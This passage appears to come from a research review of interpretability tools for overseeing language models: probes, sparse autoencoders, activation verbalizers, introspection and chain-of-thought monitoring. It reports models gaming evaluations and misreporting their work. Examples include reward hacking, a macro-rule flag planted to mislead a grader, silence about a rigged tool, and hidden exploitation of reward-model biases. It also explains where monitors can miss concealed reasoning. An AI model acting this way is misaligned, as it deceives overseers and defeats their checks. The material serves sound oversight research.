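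The study shows that an overseer who failed to save the original activations would lose little, on average, by having the same model reread the conversation. The loss nearly disappears if the model rereads the exact text. Oldfield and colleagues recomputed their "original" activations from saved tokens, and these worked almost exactly as well as the live ones. The study doesn't show that text alone would work as well, because the monitor still receives activations in all the altered versions.

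The original activations matter more in some cases than the average suggests. For about one in six of the test anecdotes with Qwen3-14B, paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference. All the methods did worse on these anecdotes, with the margin's AUROC as much as 0.275 lower than on the others, but the monitors with original activations often had a larger lead. Plausibly, these are close decisions that depend on wording, though Oldfield and colleagues leave the cause open. The original activations also helped monitors forecast how Qwen3-14B would respond to a hint it had not yet seen.

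### Probes for cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, makes a stronger case for activations, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The study covers three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. On three common agent benchmarks, Goodfire found it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates depend on a fairly broad definition, with examples ranging from copying a remembered solution to recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests.

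The researchers found a direction in the activations by taking the difference in means on simple, artificial coding examples. They then looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about designing a processor to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid information in the maps for its own later use. These passages are good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure and not just to code.

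The word "know" in the title also needs more support, because in both passages someone or something else is doing the cheating. The direction can therefore respond to cheating as a topic, and an agent that reads a bug report about a rigged test might activate it without cheating. Showing that the model uses the signal when it cheats would require changing the signal and observing what the model does.

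Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch some reward hacking that language models miss when reading the written reasoning. If this holds up, activations can supplement at least those text monitors. But on METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents from 21 models, the best text monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. With access to the written reasoning, they caught 80 to 90 per cent of bad runs at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Goodfire used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of monitor is better.

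A clearer advantage of probes is that they need little computation. A probe on 2,880 activations needs 2,880 multiplications per token, less than a millionth of what gpt-oss-120b performs to produce the token, whereas a second language model has to process the whole transcript. Copying activations out of the chips that run the model takes more work than running the probe. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built software for this that slows the model by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent when it processes texts in bulk, and by about 6 per cent when it serves users at moderate load. A developer could therefore run probes on all traffic and use text monitors only on the runs the probes flag.

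Activations may also reveal information before the text does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire researchers tried to predict a model's final answer partway through its written reasoning, using a probe on its activations or a monitor that reads the text so far. If the probe were right 90 per cent of the time at some point and the text monitor 40 per cent, the activations would contain much about the answer that the text had not yet revealed. Goodfire calls this gap performativity. The later reasoning might still be useful, since the model could be checking its answer.

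### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list everything in an activation without choosing the concepts beforehand. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

loss = (length of h − ĥ)² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

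Each feature i has a direction dᵢ of length 1 and a strength fᵢ for the current input. The list eᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when the feature is active. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. The loss rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ, and the penalty λ favours low total feature strength. As with a transcoder's features, a name like "deception" is a hypothesis based on the texts that activate the feature.

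Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can reproduce the activation with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third can reproduce it alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty favours it, but the network may still treat the two numbers separately. With λ = 1, the SAE also lowers the strength from 5 to 4.5, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6). Newer SAEs use other penalties to avoid this shrinkage, but every SAE leaves some error.

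The error can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that replacing the real activations at a single layer with a reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying several layers at once could make this worse. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but noted that converting prediction errors into compute is difficult, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

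Nanda's team became more doubtful about SAEs in 2025, after trying to use them to detect harmful intent in prompts. Probes built from a few SAE features worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did clearly worse than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. Google DeepMind then gave SAE research a lower priority. The result is evidence against using SAEs to detect concepts that researchers can already label, but weaker evidence against using them to discover unexpected ones, for which no labelled examples exist.

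Researchers also disagree about whether SAEs are good for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. One paper concluded that simple baselines outperform SAEs, and another that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The two papers inspired *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a comic rap battle by an academic adviser.

A complete list of features might not be enough for safety, even if SAEs could produce one. The 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticises the plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. The plan assumes that everything important about the model's computation corresponds to some feature on the list.

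### Whether neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view and now works at Goodfire, rejected it in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can read most neurons directly and that the best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake.

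Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier discussed in the previous section. The signal from its car detector appeared to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Researchers had found that information about cars was present and wrongly assumed that the network used it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were.

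Cammarata also has a different explanation for neurons that seem to detect several things. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

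*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tests these ideas on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this model, a router chooses among alternative feedforward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a passage about Colorado, for example, differs from most random text in many ways.

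In a more demanding test of use, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the description has to stand in for the neuron's part in the computation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons combine unrelated functions.

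inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 models and found that size matters. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the increase in loss to 2.9 per cent. But they needed more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. An overseer might be able to read any one of those neurons and still have far too many to follow.

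Research at Anthropic partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", which the Gospel shares with the program, John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

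A model could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where a model has more need to compress information, but not in feedforward neurons, where the resulting noise would do too much harm. If so, reading neurons could explain what each one contributes, but the totals in the residual stream, which later layers receive and probes often examine, would still be hard to take apart.

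Many researchers think the essay overstates the progress. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda said it did not change the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

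testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one aim of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which prompts researchers use to test their descriptions. A description that fits a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text may not cover the rare input that makes a model misbehave. For known kinds of harm, neurons are already useful without any labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

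## Putting activations into words

Probes, features and neurons each describe a small part of an activation, and someone still has to combine them into an account of what the model was doing. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary text, produces such an account directly. The account is easy to read, but a language model can write something plausible about almost anything, so an overseer needs to know whether the description reports what the activation contains or is the verbalizer's guess.

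### From an activation to text and back

The best-known method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed at Anthropic and introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the embedding of one placeholder token is replaced with an activation from the residual stream, usually taken about two thirds of the way through the layers. It then writes four or five short passages about the activation, without seeing the text that the original model was processing. The reconstructor reads only these passages and estimates the original activation.

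An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The summaries are guesses, because Opus 4.5 is given only the text, not the activations.

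Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation h, the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate ĥ, and each description earns a reward:

reward = −(length of h − ĥ)²

Training makes the better-rewarded descriptions more likely and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, without any check on whether the descriptions are true. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after the warm start.

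Researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − [average of (length of h − ĥ)²] / [average of (length of h − h̄)²]

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor estimates them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared error for each is 0.18 and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

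### Why false sentences can score well

The counting network from earlier sections has three possible pairs of hidden values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A verbalizer could describe them as "neither input is on", "one input is on" and "both inputs are on", and a reconstructor could recover each pair exactly. If the verbalizer swapped the first and last descriptions, a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap. The FVE would still be 1, even though two of the three descriptions would be false.

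*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes of this kind in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. In the test, a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original, and the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

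Anthropic's NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. The warm start is probably much of the reason, because some early runs without it began producing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

Descriptions in plain English can still mislead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description claiming that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then not lower the score. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, the reward depends on whether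 it brings the estimate closer to the activation, which a false claim can also do. Training therefore puts the least pressure on the claim about what the model is deciding, which is the part an overseer cares about most.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Interventions can test things that reconstruction can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which someone sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentions a rabbit before the model has written any of the second line.

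The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and subtracting the original version from the edited one gave a direction Δ. They added it to the real activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α · (length of h) · Δ / (length of Δ)

The number α sets the strength. When it was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported that this succeeded about half the time, with some odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

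The experiment shows that this activation influences the rhyme, but the edit contained the word "mouse" and may simply have made the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, which produced many more odd answers than steering in a random direction.

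Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which adding the direction works like adding an instruction to the prompt. Adding it would have the same effect whether it changed a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The weaker reading is safer, especially as the original behaviour was fragile and Anthropic's researchers could not reproduce it through the company's public interface.

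### How often the descriptions are wrong

Verbalizers confabulate, meaning they invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were typically right more often than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore advise reading for repeated themes and confirming anything important by other means.

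*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text, which contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of them. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" resemble "Grizzell", so the activation may have roughly encoded the name.

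A judge that saw only these descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas in Anthropic's own study the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

Dingeto's results suggest that the verbalizer invents details because many are missing from the activation. Changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims from a released NLA. This figure is a lower bound, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But probes also recovered specific facts from these activations much less accurately than the general subject.

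Training can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a judge rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that it refuted. Accuracy improved substantially, although using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague. The method only applies to claims that someone can check against a text. Statements about what a model believes or intends have no measured error rate, because no text records the right answer.

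### Testing for unspoken awareness of a test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

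Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of them. Even if only one description in a thousand wrongly suggested a test, this rule would falsely flag about 5 per cent of transcripts.

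Two of 50 real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The share counted as aware exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. On six evaluations, adding a direction associated with being tested raised that share, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Making the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

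Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded in the same way. This objection is strong for the rewritten prompts, because the rewriting changed exactly those qualities. It is weaker for the steering result, because the steering direction came from a prompt explicitly stating that the model was being tested. But steering shows only that the verbalizer can detect the idea of a test once researchers have added it.

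The NLA had a different weakness in the blackmail evaluation. Its descriptions mentioned awareness less often than the model's responses did, partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a long response. But even descriptions of the tokens right beside an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the model is unaware just because the descriptions don't mention awareness.

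### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned any others. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found some that did. This case is the most convincing because the confirmation came from the training data, not from another interpretation of the activations.

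In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Given the blackmail result, the absence of earlier references is weak evidence for that conclusion.

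In a later audit, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions of the model's activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned in its written output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled audit on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover why the model behaved this way. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which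 agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer never revealed the link to reward models.

The researchers initialized this NLA from the misaligned model itself, so the verbalizer's own parameters had been trained on the fictional study. The verbalizer could in principle have described the study from its own training, without finding it in the activation. Either way, the description would help an auditor looking for the cause of the behaviour, but it would be an inspection of that forward pass only if it were drawn from the activation.

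The computation needed to generate descriptions limits how much of a conversation anyone can examine. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a stretch of text to reduce the number of descriptions. Averaging helped to detect fabricated information, which left traces throughout the passage, but made it harder to find a secret word that was readable mainly at one position.

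### Oracles trained on known answers

An activation oracle answers specific questions about an activation, such as whether the text is positive in tone. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some questions concerned instructions hidden in a system prompt, some asked for a yes-or-no classification of a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activations. Unlike an NLA, an oracle is trained on correct answers, which limits its training to questions researchers already know how to answer.

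The oracles were then tested on extracting secrets from models trained to keep them. In one game, a model gives hints about a word without stating it. The oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Methods that need less compute were still competitive. For one of the three kinds of secret in the study, the oracle did worse than a method that starts the user's message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

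It is hard to tell how an oracle arrives at a correct answer, because it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem as text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues addressed it by training models on facts about 100 fictional people, then giving them only a person's name. On open-weight models, an oracle that had never been trained on these facts answered about 14 per cent of questions about the person correctly, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35 per cent correctly. The facts weren't in the text, so the extra correct answers had to come from the activations. But most answers were wrong, and the oracles gave no useful indication of which ones to trust.

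A question can also lead an oracle to make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points. An NLA description is not prompted by a question, so a mention of Russian in it is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked about Russian.

### Asking the model itself

A model has access to its own activations as it answers, so perhaps it could report on them without a second model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this on eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered the residual stream while a model processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything in its computation had changed. Sham runs used the same questions without any alteration, and other runs used a random disturbance. A separate copy of the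 model saw only the visible text.

None of the models could reliably tell real alterations from shams. The AUROC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs from the two models tested most thoroughly, where guessing gives 0.5. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B always answered no. Mistral-7B answered yes in 95 per cent of altered runs, which would have made it look good at detecting alterations if it had not also answered yes in 90 per cent of shams.

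The models' activations contained the information needed to report the change. Linear probes at the altered layer detected it with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test examples. A copy of Qwen that Ferrara had trained to report such changes answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams. The ordinary version always answered no, but its stated confidence was lower in altered runs, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.86 in shams, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

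These models had no training in noticing artificial damage to their activations, so the result is only weak evidence about larger models or more natural states. Ferrara cites an earlier experiment at Anthropic in which production models sometimes noticed an injected concept, and occasionally named it, with no false alarms in 100 sham trials. The result with these models still shows that information in a model's activations may not reach its answers.

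*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a third role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B beside the user and the assistant. The observer uses the same parameters as the assistant and has access to the activations that produced the assistant's answer. In the first stage of training, it learned to predict facts about the assistant's next response and to identify traits that a hidden system prompt had given the assistant. Reinforcement learning then trained it to reason about questions whose answers researchers could check by running the assistant, such as how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt.

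They tested the observer on five kinds of unwanted behaviour, including flattery, lying under pressure and reward hacking. The table shows the average AUROC when each method answers without reasoning first.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the assistant | 0.776 |
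| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper treats the last row as evidence that sharing the assistant's parameters helps. It probably does, but the gap is a poor measure of how much. Both of those models also scored well below the external model without this training, so the training data may have suited them badly. When the methods could reason first, the observer's lead over an external monitor almost vanished (0.823 against 0.822). The reward-hacking test had only 40 examples, and the study did not compare the observer with a monitor that reads the assistant's written reasoning.

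Training the observer also changed the assistant. The AUROC for a simple follow-up question rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The cause is unclear. The paper recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

### Telling internal state from visible text

The observer may be introspecting, or it may have learned to predict the assistant as an outsider would, a possibility the paper raises. The most direct way to distinguish the two is to change the internal state while keeping the text the same. In the counting network, someone could set the inputs to (1, 0) but replace the hidden values with those from (1, 1). An observer using the visible inputs would report that one input is on, while an observer using the hidden values would report that both are.

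In a language model, the altered state can also affect the report without the model having detected anything. Adding a direction for "ocean" might make the word appear in any answer, including one about the model's own state. Ferrara calls this leakage. Researchers can help rule it out by comparing the alteration with random disturbances that affect the output equally, or by using alterations too weak to change the output. If the report still tracks the alteration under those conditions, leakage is a poor explanation.

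The best test of a verbalizer or oracle uses information that the target model has and the describing model lacks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues' test avoids this problem by using fictional people, but the test on the misaligned Haiku model does not.

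Comparing descriptions of activations with the original text also requires a model that can read the text well. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. Qwen was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text, so the descriptions provided information that asking it directly did not. But Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate still with only the text, which shows that the text contained evidence Qwen had failed to report.

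The observer study lacks a similar control, which would be to train a second observer on the same questions but have the model reread a paraphrased transcript. Oldfield and colleagues found that rereading the exact text preserved nearly all of a monitor's accuracy, so shared parameters may matter more than the original activations.

A description of a belief needs one more check, because a state can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. If an NLA describes a model as refusing to blackmail because it suspects it is being tested, suppressing that suspicion should make blackmail more likely, and an equally disruptive random change should not.

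## Written reasoning as the readable part of the computation

People can read a model's written reasoning directly, but they need an activation verbalizer to translate its activations into text, and the verbalizer may invent some of that text. Later forward passes also use the written reasoning as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about forty others, uses this fact to argue that hard tasks force a model to write down some of its reasoning.

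### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

A transformer can return results to its bottom layer only by writing them as tokens, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in one pass when each step depends on the one before. For tasks with enough sequential steps, it therefore has to use the text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read this text by default, because the model learned to use words from human writing.

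Written reasoning is also useful to inspect because developers reward reasoning models mainly for the final answer, so the text before it can contain things that training would have removed from the answer. For example, models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

The claim about the architecture is the strongest part of the argument, but the architecture limits the number of steps a model can take in one pass, not the difficulty of the task. A model with the same number of layers needs fewer written lines if it learns to do in one pass what used to take ten.

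Dangerous behaviour may not require many steps. A model trying to copy itself out of a company's network unnoticed probably has to plan at length, but an agent with access to a production database can do serious damage with one command. Korbak and colleagues call this an open question and expect such cases to become more common as people trust AI systems with more important tasks.

Several kinds of training could make a model's written reasoning harder to read or less honest. Training on results at a much larger scale may let the wording drift from ordinary English, because nothing in the reward favours clarity. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good could teach a model to leave things out. Even training that scores only the answers can affect the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause,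 rewards that don't match what the developer wanted.

The weakest premise is that the text will contain the reasoning an overseer cares about. Suppose an agent has to write a long program and intends to leave a security hole in it. It may need pages of written reasoning to design the program, but it could decide within a single forward pass to omit one check. An overseer could then read all of those pages and find no sign of the plan. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that incriminating reasoning can stay hidden in this way even on hard tasks.

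Models also write down reasoning when they don't need to, and monitors have caught a good deal of misbehaviour because of this habit. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity, and don't know how much the success of monitoring depends on each. The distinction matters because a model could lose a habit far more easily than it could overcome a limit of its architecture. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* supports the distinction, finding that models instructed to shape their reasoning had less control over the text when they needed it to answer correctly.

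### Measuring how much fits between readable steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) quantifies the claim about architecture using circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. Counting layers would be too crude, because layers can contain very different amounts of work and new designs may not have clear layers.

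A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, which they call gates. One kind of gate combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

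depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

Steps that could run in parallel don't add to the minimum. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds, so the depth is 10. If widely believed conjectures are true, some planning problems have no such shortcut. The definition also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a huge lookup table would make every function shallow.

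For a language model, the next step is to mark some values as interpretable, such as the tokens. Each marked value u is then a function fᵤ of the marked values that came before it, and

opaque serial depth = the maximum, over interpretable values u, of depth(fᵤ)

This is the longest stretch of computation with no readable intermediate step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

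| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The four neurons in a layer work side by side, so they count once. Adding four numbers takes two rounds. The total is 9.

This is an upper bound, since a shallower circuit might exist. The same recipe gives the counting network from earlier sections a depth of 6. But its output depends only on the sum x1 + x2, so two gates are enough, one to add the inputs and one to apply the bent line that turns the sum into y.

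Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on its depth for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

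The length of the text hardly affects the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8.

The absolute numbers mean little, however, because they depend on which gates are assumed. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the depth of the same small model using more powerful gates, which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers. With these gates, each of the 22 layers that look back over a short window has a depth of 73, and each of the four that look back over the whole text has a depth of 79. The layers total 1,922, compared with 4,442 on the earlier count. The paper recommends that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

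Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that letting a model's layers choose among alternative feedforward networks probably lowers its depth, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this routing. Their software gave a depth figure of 4,096 for a model with such routing and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. The first model also had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on texts of 512 tokens, while Gemma's limit is 128,000.

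Larger differences appear when a model can pass activations from one step to the next without turning them into text. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of activations per token at each layer, and C the number of reasoning steps. The formulas show growth rates and omit constant factors.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L·(log T + log D) |
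| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T)·log D |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds final activations back into the first layer | C·L·(log T + log D) |
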